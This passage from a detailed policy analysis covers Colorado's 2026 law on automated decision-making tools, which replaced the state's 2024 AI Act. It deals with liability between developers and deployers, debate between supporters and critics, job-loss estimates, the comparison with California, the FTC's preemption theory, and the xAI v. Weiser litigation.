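The 2024 law also gave individuals no right to sue, although some lawyers thought its wording left room for argument. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new text removes those alleged ambiguities. Mabrey's criticism therefore applies to both laws, and private enforcement would be new to Colorado in this field.

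Mabrey promised the House that "we will be back next year," The Sum & Substance reported, but he gave no details of the bill he had in mind. By early December 2026, no bill text for the 2027 session appeared to be public, so it is unclear whether the bill would allow private lawsuits, end the cure period early or bring back the assessments.

### Who can still sue for discrimination

The 2026 law does not change older rights to sue. The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act protects workers, job applicants, renters and home buyers, among others. Borrowers can sue under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The contents of Justia's *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020) also list a section on civil liability for discrimination in Colorado's consumer credit code.

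These laws require people to prove discrimination, which is much harder than proving that a letter is missing. A rejected job applicant in Colorado generally has to file a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Division before going to court. The applicant can then win in two main ways.

The applicant can try to prove disparate treatment, meaning that the employer treated them worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Employers rarely admit this, so applicants usually rely on indirect evidence. They show that they were qualified but rejected, in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant has to show that this reason is a pretext. When software did the screening, the employer will cite the score as its reason. An applicant who cannot see how the software produced the score will struggle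 to show that it is a pretext.

Where the law allows it, the applicant can instead prove disparate impact by showing that a particular practice excludes one group much more than another, without having to prove intent. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. An applicant could make this claim about the Denver tool that passed older applicants at half the rate of younger ones, if the applicant can get the totals for each group.

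Many people with a real grievance have no discrimination claim. For example, the misread date that led to the Pueblo accountant's rejection is not discrimination unless the tool makes that mistake more often for members of a protected group.

Someone whom a company actively deceives may be in a better position, because the 2026 law preserves existing rights under the Consumer Protection Act. An applicant might be able to sue an employer that falsely claimed to use no software, if the applicant met the other requirements for such a suit. Leaving out a disclosure would not be enough.

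### Dividing the blame between vendor and user

Supporters count the liability rules as a gain for consumers. When a suit alleges discrimination under state law, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes this as "balanced responsibility and liability." The labor coalition PART was referring to these rules when it welcomed a path to hold developers accountable. The rules have also drawn a federal objection.

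Suppose an applicant wins $200,000 because a screening tool discriminated, and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault for how it built the tool and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring the vendor's warnings. The vendor owes $140,000 and the employer owes $60,000. This split helps an employer that would otherwise have paid the full amount, and it gives the vendor a reason to fix the tool for all its customers.

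Dividing fault can also hurt the applicant. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only the employer's $60,000. Some legal systems avoid this through joint and several liability, which lets the winner collect the full amount from any losing party. The 2026 law keeps joint and several liability only where existing law permits it.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, and the output materially influenced the decision. If an employer chooses whom to fire using software built for planning shifts, only the employer is liable.

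The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Without this ban, a large vendor could require every customer to reimburse it for discrimination claims, and a small employer would have little choice but to sign. In the example, the vendor could have passed its $140,000 on to the employer. The ban also stops an employer from making the vendor pay the employer's share. It has an exception for a vendor whose customer used the tool in an unintended way, as long as the vendor had supplied the required documentation. Both sides may still buy insurance, which somewhat weakens their incentive to prevent discrimination, though an insurer may raise the premium of a vendor whose tools attract claims.

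How much the applicant gains depends on when a software vendor is liable, which the law leaves partly open. It states that a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination suit, but also that it creates no new private right to sue. Colorado's employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and a software vendor is usually none of these. A court could read the new sentence as making vendors liable in their own right, or it could require the applicant to show first that the older law covers the vendor, for example because the vendor helped the employer discriminate. On the narrower reading, many vendors would bear no share of the fault, and the ban on shifting it to customers would rarely matter.

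## The case that the new law is practical and workable

Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who took part in the negotiations over the 2026 law, said the business community had focused on one question: "Are the disclosures something we can comply with?" According to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026), Peetz expects that companies in every industry, including small firms that use AI only to screen résumés, will have to work out what the new rules mean for them, but thinks the duties look manageable for companies of any size.

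In New York, only one in twenty of the employers that the Cornell students checked had posted an audit. If nearly every Colorado employer posts a notice because it costs little, more applicants may benefit than from an assessment that most employers avoid.

### Who supports the law, and why

Kyle Shannon made one of the fuller public defenses of the new law in a June 30 opinion piece in The Colorado Sun (2026). Shannon runs AI Salon, a Denver group of AI optimists, and a start-up whose app makes videos with AI. Shannon had testified against the 2024 law, arguing that nobody could be sure whom it covered and that it would burden companies with yearly audits, extensive reports, and expensive lawyers and technical experts. Shannon argues that the new law defines its key terms more clearly, concentrates on safety and transparency, and exposes fewer start-ups to legal risk. The Colorado Chamber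 of Commerce (2026) posted an extract from the piece on its website.

Shannon writes that the 2026 law reduces "the breadth and frequency of costly audits," which understates the change. The 2024 law required yearly impact assessments, which companies could have done themselves, and the 2026 law requires none.

Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, praised the law in general terms as a framework that protects consumers while letting companies "innovate, hire, and grow," according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

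The Colorado Hospital Association told The Gazette that health care is already highly regulated and that patients have extensive protections "regardless of the technology used." It also wanted extra safeguards for AI tools that no Colorado-based provider oversees. The law follows this reasoning closely. It exempts hospitals from most of its duties toward patients, but a health-care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado.

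The Colorado Chamber of Commerce was more guarded. Its president, Loren Furman, sat on the governor's working group and thought the bill struck a reasonable balance, but the Chamber's official position at the May 5 hearing was "amend," not "support."

Governor Polis defended the framework in March by pointing to the new rights it would give people. On the day he signed the bill, he also signed a law that requires state agencies to review their rules, and he said about that second law that "you want to have the minimum amount of regulation" that achieves the best outcome (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

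### Whether the definitions are clearer

Shannon's complaint about vagueness has some support. In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) listed 31 uses of AI and judged whether the 2024 law would treat each as a consequential decision. They answered "yes" for choosing which ads to show a user and for setting prices on shopping sites, and "maybe" for dating apps. None of these is obviously a decision about a job, a home, a loan or anything else on the law's list. The researchers were at the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that calls itself a "leading voice for free enterprise" and had no reason to read the law narrowly. But a cautious company lawyer might have read it the same way.

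The 2026 law answers some of these questions. It expressly excludes advertising, product recommendations and search. A difference in price counts only if it is likely to limit someone's access to one of the listed fields, such as housing or insurance. It also defines meaningful human review.

The law also does not define "commercially reasonable," and lawyers disagree about whether its central test is broader or narrower than the old one. The law firm Mintz thinks that replacing "substantial factor" with "materially influence" broadens the law, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). But the new test also requires the output to affect the result, a requirement the old test lacked.

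### Duties that follow what each company knows

Supporters like that the 2026 law divides duties according to what each party can know. With a tenant-screening tool, the vendor must describe the tool because the landlord cannot know what data it was trained on, and the landlord must describe the decision because the vendor cannot know which applicants were turned away.

The 2024 law already had separate duties for developers and deployers, but the new law does more to protect companies from responsibility for things outside their knowledge. Its definition of a developer excludes any company whose component ends up in a decision-making tool without that company's actual knowledge. If a customer changes what a tool is for, the original maker is no longer its developer. The weakness is that a vendor describes its training data only "to the extent known," and a landlord using the tool passes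 on only what the vendor supplied, so information the vendor lacks can be missing from the landlord's account too.

The law also lets some organizations use procedures they already have. A school that must follow the federal student-privacy law can give notices, correct records and hear appeals through its existing channels. The Sum & Substance reported that school districts were among those that found the 2024 law too burdensome. At the May hearing, the state's association of school executives and largest teachers' union both supported the replacement.

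Peetz said liability was the hardest subject in the negotiations. Business groups and consumer advocates had disagreed in 2025 over a proposal for joint and several liability, and they settled on dividing fault between developer and deployer. Rodriguez originally wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination. He said on the Chamber's podcast that he now expects the liability rules to give them a reason to do so before they sell a product.

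### Why civil-rights groups testified in favor

The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative spoke in favor of the bill on May 5. Their support matters to the defense because none of them represents the companies the law regulates.

The Colorado General Assembly's hearing summary gives each group's position but not its reasons. Adam Fox, the health initiative's deputy director and a member of the working group, explained his position by telling the committee that all sides had made concessions over many hours of negotiation, Colorado Newsline reported. That is an argument for keeping the deal, but it doesn't show how well the deal protects patients.

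The other two groups had recently wanted more than the 2026 law provides. The ACLU of Colorado signed the Public Interest Coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, which lists impact assessments and direct notice to consumers among what the signers liked about the 2024 law. The 2026 law drops the assessments and allows a public posting to serve as notice. Both groups also backed the AI Sunshine Act in 2025, according to Government Technology. They probably concluded that the 2026 bill was the best they could get, much as organized labor did.

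They may also have valued the requirement that companies make their notices reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. Another provision they may have valued is human review, which could help an applicant whom a tool marks down for an employment gap caused by illness. But the public record does not show whether either provision led the coalition to express confidence in the law.

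### Where the 30,000 lost jobs come from

Shannon wrote that, by one estimate, the 2024 law put 30,000 Colorado jobs and $5.5 billion of the state's output at risk by 2030. Both numbers come from the institute's *Unintended Costs*. In describing the institute, the report calls the founders business and community leaders and does not name a sponsor for the study.

The online version of Common Sense Institute (2025) gives three scenarios for how the law would affect companies that develop AI. All three draw on a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which found that venture capital investment in Europe fell after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect.

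| What the institute assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | Output lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital deals fall by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| The amount raised per deal falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |

The institute called the second scenario "more likely" than the first. Shannon quoted the third, which is about 40 times larger than the second.

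The jump comes from applying nearly the same percentage to a much larger amount. In the institute's example for 2026, Colorado's economy grows by $28 billion, which brings $292 million in venture capital. Losing 39.6% of that venture capital would cost about $116 million. But the institute also estimates that technology accounts for a fifth of the state's economy. A fifth of the growth is $5.6 billion, and 40% of that is $2.2 billion, or 19 times the venture capital loss.

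The institute defended the wider scenario by calling the lost venture capital "just the tip of the iceberg." Slower investment could well hurt more than start-ups, but a finding about the money European start-ups raised per deal does not show that a whole sector's growth would fall by the same proportion. Much of that sector does not make tools for hiring, lending or housing decisions. The GDPR is also a poor comparison for Colorado's law because it covers nearly all handling of personal data.

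The institute's forecast for deployers rests on an even simpler assumption, a 1% increase in production costs in six industries, including health care, finance and housing. With that increase, its model projected about 40,000 lost jobs in 2030. The institute called the 1% "highly conservative" but said it chose the figure partly because data were limited. For a lender with 200 employees and $30 million in annual costs, 1% is $300,000 a year.

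The institute's separate estimate for hiring and other personnel decisions is far lower. It assumed that employers would spend 5% to 10% more on personnel technology, which, using the national averages it cites, comes to $12 to $24 per employee, or roughly $2,400 to $4,700 a year for the same lender. That estimate covers only part of the lender's duties, and legal advice costs a small company more per head than a large one. Even so, the gap between the two estimates shows how little anyone knew about the real cost.

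The report also mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so it assigns no value to a job or loan that an assessment might have saved. Its summary lists $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the main text gives $8.9 billion as lost business sales and $4.1 billion as lost personal income.

The institute modeled only the 2024 law. A company that switches from assessments to notices will presumably save money, but calculating the savings would require a similar estimate for the 2026 law.

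### Whether the 2024 law drove companies away

Shannon also cited a 2026 report by the Colorado Chamber Foundation as evidence that the 2024 law "helped instigate a Colorado tech-exodus." The foundation, which belongs to the same business lobby that pressed for the law's replacement, counted 98 companies that had left Colorado, cut back there or chosen another state for a new site since 2019. The count includes companies of all kinds, not only technology firms.

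According to The Gazette (2026), 27 of the 98 losses happened in 2025. The other 71 happened from 2019 through 2024, an average of about 12 a year. Losses began well before Polis signed the AI law in May 2024, but the 2025 total was more than double the earlier yearly average.

The increase fits both Shannon's explanation and others. In August, the Common Sense Institute (2026) attributed Colorado's weakening competitive position to cost, taxes and population. It cited a CNBC ranking that put the state 49th for cost of living, and noted that for the first time since 2004, more people had left Colorado for other states than had arrived from them.

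The destinations also suggest that AI regulation was not the main cause. Texas took 21 of the 98, but second-place California has been writing its own rules on automated decisions. The 2025 losses included AGC Biologics, a drug manufacturer that moved 267 jobs to Washington state, and True Anomaly, a space company that expanded in California, according to Kiowa County Press (2026).

The foundation acknowledged that companies often do not disclose why they move. But another story in The Gazette (2026) reported that a multibillion-dollar technology company planning to leave Colorado named the AI law as a concern and compared it with the European Union's AI Act. Senator Lisa Frizell said the law "actually ran some off" because it signaled that Colorado was not open for business, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Polis wanted the law replaced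 but disputed that there was an exodus, telling the Wall Street Journal that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, PYMNTS reported.

A law can affect decisions before it takes effect, and a company choosing where to sign a ten-year lease in 2025 would have considered rules due in 2026. But a company would not have escaped the 2024 law by moving its headquarters, because the law applied to developers and deployers doing business in Colorado. A vendor that moved from Boulder to Austin and kept selling hiring software to Colorado employers would have kept the same duties. The move would have freed it from the law only in its own hiring, and only if it stopped recruiting Coloradans.

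Showing that the law caused departures would require comparing AI companies with other firms, or Colorado with similar states, before and after May 2024. A total of 98 companies across all industries is not enough to establish this. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the law worried some companies and that at least one included it among its reasons for leaving.

### Small businesses gain less than start-ups

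Supporters often describe the 2026 law as relief for small businesses. The amount of relief depends on whether a business uses decision-making tools or builds them.

Suppose a property manager in Grand Junction with 12 employees uses a tenant-screening score. The 2024 law would already have excused the company from the risk program and the impact assessment if it met certain conditions, so repealing those duties saves it nothing. It does benefit from the end of the duty of care, and can now post a general notice instead of contacting each applicant. But it now has to keep compliance records for three years, while the record-keeping rule in the 2024 law concerned the impact assessments, which the company would not have had to do.

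A 12-person start-up that sells the screening tool gains much more. The 2024 law had no exemption for small developers, so the start-up would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination, document how it had tested for bias, publish a summary and report to the attorney general any discrimination it discovered. It now has to provide only basic documentation and updates. Shannon's argument is strongest for companies like this one, although Shannon's own video app would probably have been outside both laws, since it is not used to decide whether anyone gets a job or a home.

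Shannon's claim that the new law "limits the number of startups" it covers is harder to defend. The law excludes some products, but Zweifel-Keegan finds no threshold for revenue or number of employees, and the law covers nonprofits too. An earlier bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B-1009* (2025), would have exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, but a committee rejected it 8-4.

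There is a reasonable case for having no size threshold. A renter turned away because of someone else's eviction record is no better off if the landlord is small, and posting a link is a small burden even for a small company.

### How the law compares with California's

Shannon called California's AI regulations the "gold standard" and said Colorado's new law is similar, but did not name a particular California law. The closest match is the rules on automated decisions under California's consumer privacy act, which take effect the same day as Colorado's law. The table is based on Zweifel-Keegan's comparison.

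| | Colorado's 2026 law | California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations of any size | Businesses with about $28 million in annual revenue, or personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such data |
| Which tools | Those that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes it | Those that substantially replace human decision-making |
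| Notice before the decision | A public posting that such a tool is in use and how to learn more | How the tool works, what rights the person has and what happens if they opt out |
| Opt-out | None | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or an exception applies |
| Human appeal | Yes, to the extent commercially reasonable | Yes, if the business chooses this instead of an opt-out |
| Information available afterward | The tool's role and, on request, its name, its developer and the types and sources of data | On request, how the tool processed the person's data, what output it gave and how the business used that output |

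California's rules cover fewer companies than Colorado's but require more of them. The accountant in Pueblo would probably be better off under California's rules if the employer were large enough. No recruiter looked at the application, so the tool replaced human judgment, and the accountant could ask for the actual output. California's rules wouldn't help the renter in Grand Junction if the property manager fell below all three thresholds. They also wouldn't help an applicant whose recruiter properly analyzed every résumé along with its score.

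California also lets an employer avoid offering an opt-out or appeal if it uses a hiring tool solely to assess how well applicants would do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer relying on this exception needs some evidence that its tool qualifies, which gives it a reason to test the tool. Colorado's 2026 law offers no comparable incentive.

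Colorado's law lacks the thresholds that would protect the smallest start-ups, and the opt-out and fuller explanation that would help the people those companies make decisions about. Someone who admires California's approach could therefore object to either omission.

### A weaker law now or a stronger one later

Many supporters, including some who wanted more, base their case on timing. Lawmakers had already postponed the 2024 law once. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025), who would have had to enforce the law, recommended a year's delay because its obligations were "likely to include unintended and unfortunate consequences." By May 2026 a lawsuit had suspended enforcement.

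The choice between the laws depends on how much good each would do and how likely the 2024 law was to survive intact and be enforced. An advocate who thinks the 2026 law would do 30% as much good as the 2024 law should prefer it unless the older law had at least a 30% chance of surviving and being enforced. Many people would have put that chance below 30%, because the governor, the attorney general and the 2024 law's own sponsor were all seeking changes. Someone who thinks the new law does only 5% as much good might still have chosen to wait.

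This argument treats the chance of enforcement as fixed, but people lobbying against the 2024 law could influence that chance. Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute made this point when lawmakers postponed the law in August 2025, writing in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) that the delay gave the industry another session to weaken the law or have it repealed. If each delay wins further concessions, opponents have good reason to seek another delay.

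The argument also looks better if the 2026 law leads to a stronger one. Labor groups called it a first step, but Rodriguez seemed to want a break from the issue. He told reporters he hoped people were "not coming back next year saying, 'Oh God, here we go again,'" according to the Miami Herald.

### Money and closed doors

Rodriguez blamed the 2024 law's defeat on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence AI policy. He did not give a total, but he told a Senate committee that lawmakers could have used the money to build a new wing on the Capitol.

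Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* cites an Axios analysis of state records, which found that more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill in the six-day special session of August 2025. Colorado has 100 legislators. Amazon, large health-care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired several lobbyists.

Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, attributed all 150 lobbyists to the technology industry, which goes further than the Axios analysis. The count includes health-care companies and does not indicate that every client wanted a weaker law. It also covers 2025, before the working group existed. The count supports Rodriguez's complaint that outside interests put great effort into the issue, but it does not show how much they spent or what they gained.

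Business groups claimed the outcome as a success. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) counts the AI rewrite among their major wins. The Chamber said it defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed that session.

The Chamber had also recommended that Polis convene the working group, which met in private. Polis, who had called for a moratorium on state AI laws, chose its members. But they included consumer and labor advocates as well as business representatives, and all of them had to agree. Supporters at the Senate hearing emphasized that the group had spent six months and hundreds of hours on the bill, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

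Negotiating in private had a practical advantage, because negotiators can offer a concession without having their own side attack it before the other side has answered. When lawmakers announced a deal in August 2025, lobbyists defeated it within half a day.

Consumer advocates also had some bargaining power when the group reached its agreement in March 2026, because the 2024 law was still due to start on June 30 and the court had not yet suspended it. Companies that refused to compromise risked having to comply with the stricter law, which may help explain why they accepted the rules on liability and the ban on contracts that shift the blame for discrimination. But after two years of attempts to rewrite the law, companies also had reason to expect another delay.

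The private talks left less for the legislature to decide in public. Only a few lawmakers had taken part in the negotiations over the previous two years, and members of the group repeatedly asked other lawmakers not to change the bill. The public had four days, including a weekend, between the bill's introduction and its first hearing. Lawmakers did shorten the period for fixing violations and add an end date. On May 9, backers withdrew a further amendment that went beyond the deal, and the House passed the bill the same day.

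## The objection that the new law still goes too far

Only one of Colorado's 35 senators, Republican Lynda Zamora Wilson of Colorado Springs, voted against the 2026 law. Opposition was wider outside the legislature, where conservative commentators in Colorado warned of lawsuits and red tape, and federal officials argued that even the narrower law may conflict with federal law.

### Lawsuits and red tape

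As the 2026 session ended, The Gazette conceded in its editorial *A flawed AI bill Polis might have to sign* that the bill was "a marked improvement over the 2024 law" and that Polis had little choice but to sign it, because the older law would otherwise take effect. But the newspaper thought the bill would probably do more harm than good. It predicted "a torrent of litigation" from "disgruntled consumers" and complained that the new law touches nearly every industry in the state.

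The Gazette is largely right about the law's breadth. The law can cover almost any business that hires in Colorado if it uses a tool to score applicants, and it does not exempt small firms. A retailer, one of the newspaper's examples, has duties under the law when it uses such a tool to screen job applicants, but not when its website recommends shoes.

The prediction of lawsuits is much weaker. Consumers cannot sue under the 2026 law, which only the attorney general can enforce. They can sue for discrimination under older laws, as they could before. The new law might add some cases indirectly, because a rejected applicant can learn which tool a company used, and the rules for dividing fault give a plaintiff's lawyer a reason to sue the vendor too. The legislature's fiscal analysts expected few new cases.

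The Gazette's better objection is that people could challenge a decision even when a human without software would have reached the same one. If a recruiter had misread the date on the Pueblo accountant's résumé, the company would have owed no disclosure or review. An employer could escape the law by going back to unaided recruiters, who may be no more accurate than the software. Defenders can reply that a flaw in a tool can affect every application it scores, while a recruiter's mistake affects only one. Federal credit law avoids the inconsistency by requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a program made it.

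A company must send the first disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome, whether or not anyone complains. The newspaper understates this burden when it says companies must explain a tool's role if a consumer alleges that they used one.

The Gazette cites Palantir as evidence that regulation drives companies away. The data-analysis company announced in February 2026 that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and the pending AI law was reportedly one factor. But that was the 2024 law, not the new one, and Palantir could not have escaped it just by moving its headquarters.

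### Whether regulation suits the largest companies

*‘Doing something’ on AI will backfire*, a Denver Gazette column by Sengenberger, criticizes the new law and three other AI bills that Colorado lawmakers passed in 2026. The other three restrict how health insurers and therapists use AI and set rules for chatbots. Sengenberger praises Zamora Wilson as the only Republican senator to oppose all four bills but does not report the senator's reasons, so the vote cannot be attributed to any particular argument in the column.

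Sengenberger argues that regulators can sometimes deal adequately with problems after they happen but are bad at predicting them. This argument counts more against the 2024 law, which required companies to assess the risk of discrimination in advance. The 2026 law dropped those assessments and applies mostly after a person has been turned down.

Sengenberger also argues that large technology companies welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors. The economic reasoning is plausible. A compliance bill of $30,000 is 3% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $1 million a year and 0.003% for a company that takes in $1 billion. The 2026 law has no size threshold, so it does not offset that difference.

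But technology companies spent two years and a good deal of money fighting the 2024 law, which had the more expensive duties. If the largest companies wanted high barriers to entry, they should have defended it. Sengenberger's evidence that technology companies shaped this year's laws comes from the chatbot bill. Several parents whose children had died by suicide opposed that bill, and one couple wrote that it "opens doors for tech to self-regulate and shield tech from liability." They were asking for a stricter law, whereas Sengenberger wants fewer rules.

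### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The federal objection began with President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models." The order thus assumed that federal law overrides such state laws in at least some circumstances.

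The FTC released a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, after a 2-0 vote. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes its reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices.
2. AI companies market their products as trying to give the most accurate answer they can, and consumers trust them to do so.
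3. A company that secretly designs its model to put some other goal ahead of accuracy therefore deceives consumers. Ordinary mistakes by a model do not count.
4. A state law against algorithmic discrimination could press developers to distort accurate outputs so as to avoid liability for uneven results between groups.
5. A company cannot excuse deception by pointing to a state law, so federal law overrides the state law wherever the two conflict.

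As an example of deception, the FTC describes a company that trains its model to correct what the developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts, without telling users. In a footnote, the agency acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but adds that the new version "poses many of the same concerns." The law firm Spencer Fane reports that the FTC objects to the section on discrimination, which the agency believes still makes AI companies liable for how customers use their products.

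### Testing the theory against the 2026 law

The 2026 law does not require anyone to change an output. A company that corrects a wrong date in an applicant's file can leave the score unchanged, and human review may change the decision without changing the score.

The FTC therefore has to rely on pressure from liability. But the section it cites applies Colorado's existing discrimination laws to automated tools without creating a new test for discrimination. Employers were already liable for unlawful discrimination, with or without software, so the section puts little new pressure on them. The FTC may be right about vendors, who could face more pressure if a court reads the 2026 law as making them liable in their own right. Even then, they would be liable only for unlawful discrimination.

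The pressure argument is also too broad, because it applies equally to Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, which already allows disparate-impact claims. If that kind of liability pushes companies into deceiving people, Title VII has been doing so for decades.

The FTC also assumes that making a tool less discriminatory makes it less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls this false and contrary to more than a decade of research on AI systems. The Denver employer's tool, for example, gives extra points for a recent degree. If a recent degree has nothing to do with job performance, removing the points makes the ranking fairer to older applicants and more accurate. If it does predict performance, the employer may be able to defend the points as necessary for the job.

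A criterion that predicts performance only slightly is the difficult case. A cautious vendor might drop it to avoid a lawsuit it would probably have won, making the ranking a little less accurate. The FTC's worry is realistic here, but the change is deceptive only if the vendor misleads someone about it.

The FTC's evidence about marketing comes from chatbots. The agency quotes Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion," and refers to people who ask such systems for medical advice or help with homework. Colorado's law has an exemption for general-purpose chatbots, so the products the FTC describes and those the law covers overlap very little.

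An employer that buys a hiring tool is the customer relying on the vendor's claims. Colorado requires the vendor to tell the employer about the tool's known limitations and any material update. A vendor that reweighted its scores without telling the employer could violate both the Colorado law and the FTC Act.

The FTC also accepts that a company may put other goals ahead of accuracy if it discloses this clearly and conspicuously, and not just in its terms of service. The vendor could state prominently that its tool gives no weight to graduation dates. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) points out that disclosure lets companies comply with both laws, which weakens the claim that they conflict.

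### Why a policy statement cannot override a state law

Congress can expressly override, or preempt, state law, but the FTC Act contains no provision that does so, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC relies instead on implied conflict, which a court can find if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

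In either case, the state law must conflict with something that has the force of law, such as a federal statute or a binding regulation. A policy statement doesn't have that force; it tells the public how an agency intends to use its existing powers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the proposal is not a rule and creates no new legal obligations by itself. A court would have to decide whether Section 5 itself conflicts with Colorado's law, and PPC Land reported that no federal court had yet ruled on the theory.

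The theory could reach a court in at least two ways. A company facing a case from Colorado's attorney general could raise it as a defense, or the FTC could sue a vendor that had secretly altered its outputs, and the vendor could blame Colorado. Arnold & Porter advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for legitimate, disclosed reasons.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also remains a proposal. The Federal Register published it on July 7 with no effective date, and comments closed on July 31. The FTC did not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

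### Objections from both sides

State Attorneys General (2026), a joint comment from several states, urged the FTC not to adopt the statement. The attorneys general objected to the premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable, and wrote that the agency appears to misunderstand how state and federal consumer laws interact. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that the statement violates the First Amendment, goes beyond Section 5, and cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. According to Open Markets Institute's *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight*, another filing argued that no single, objective standard of accuracy exists because developers' choices of data and design shape every output.

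Groups that usually oppose regulation also had doubts. TechFreedom (2026), which favors light technology regulation, told the FTC that it had not explained how the First Amendment would let it use its power over deception this way. The free-market R Street warned of "a real Pandora's Box" and wanted the agency to deal narrowly with state laws that burden interstate commerce, without policing algorithms' output. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but urged it to be restrained about its own authority. If the agency can punish companies because their models favor Colorado's idea of fairness, it could later punish them for output that departs from the federal government's view of what is true.

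### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, had already raised related arguments in court when the FTC published its proposal. It sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026, three weeks before lawmakers introduced the replacement bill.

xAI argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the 2024 law would force it to alter Grok to promote Colorado's views, "racial justice in particular." It mainly challenged the definition of algorithmic discrimination. The law prohibited unlawful differential treatment but exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." In xAI's view, the state was banning discrimination it disliked while allowing discrimination it favored. The complaint also quoted Weiser, the defendant, who had said in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic"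 and needed fixing.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the federal government intervene in an equal-protection case if the US attorney general certifies it as important to the public. The judge allowed the intervention the same day. The department argued that companies monitoring their tools for unequal results would feel pressure to adjust them until the inequalities disappeared. It wrote in its complaint that the 2024 law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

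### What the April 27 order does

Accounts of the court's April 27 order differ. According to the headline of *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, a federal court had blocked the law's enforcement, but the article explains that the parties had agreed to the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as agreeing not to enforce the law against xAI.

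In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint motion from xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, citing the cost of litigation, judicial efficiency and the public interest. The judge did not rule against Colorado, which had agreed to wait, or consider whether the 2024 law was constitutional.

The order is broader than Jenner & Block's description. It bars Weiser from starting any investigation or enforcement action over the violations it covers, and does not limit this to xAI. It also expressly extends to any legislation enacted that session "replacing or amending" the 2024 law, so it covers the 2026 law.

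The protection lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the state's final adoption of its rules. If Colorado adopts them on January 1, 2027, the company has until January 29. If the court then rules on April 1, the attorney general can never pursue violations committed on or before April 15, unless the court changes its order. The Fort Collins lender that sent 100 faulty letters in February would pay no penalty, even without using the 60-day cure period.

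The order does not change the law's start date, so from January 1 companies will have duties that the state cannot yet enforce. It also does not stop rejected applicants from suing for discrimination under older laws.

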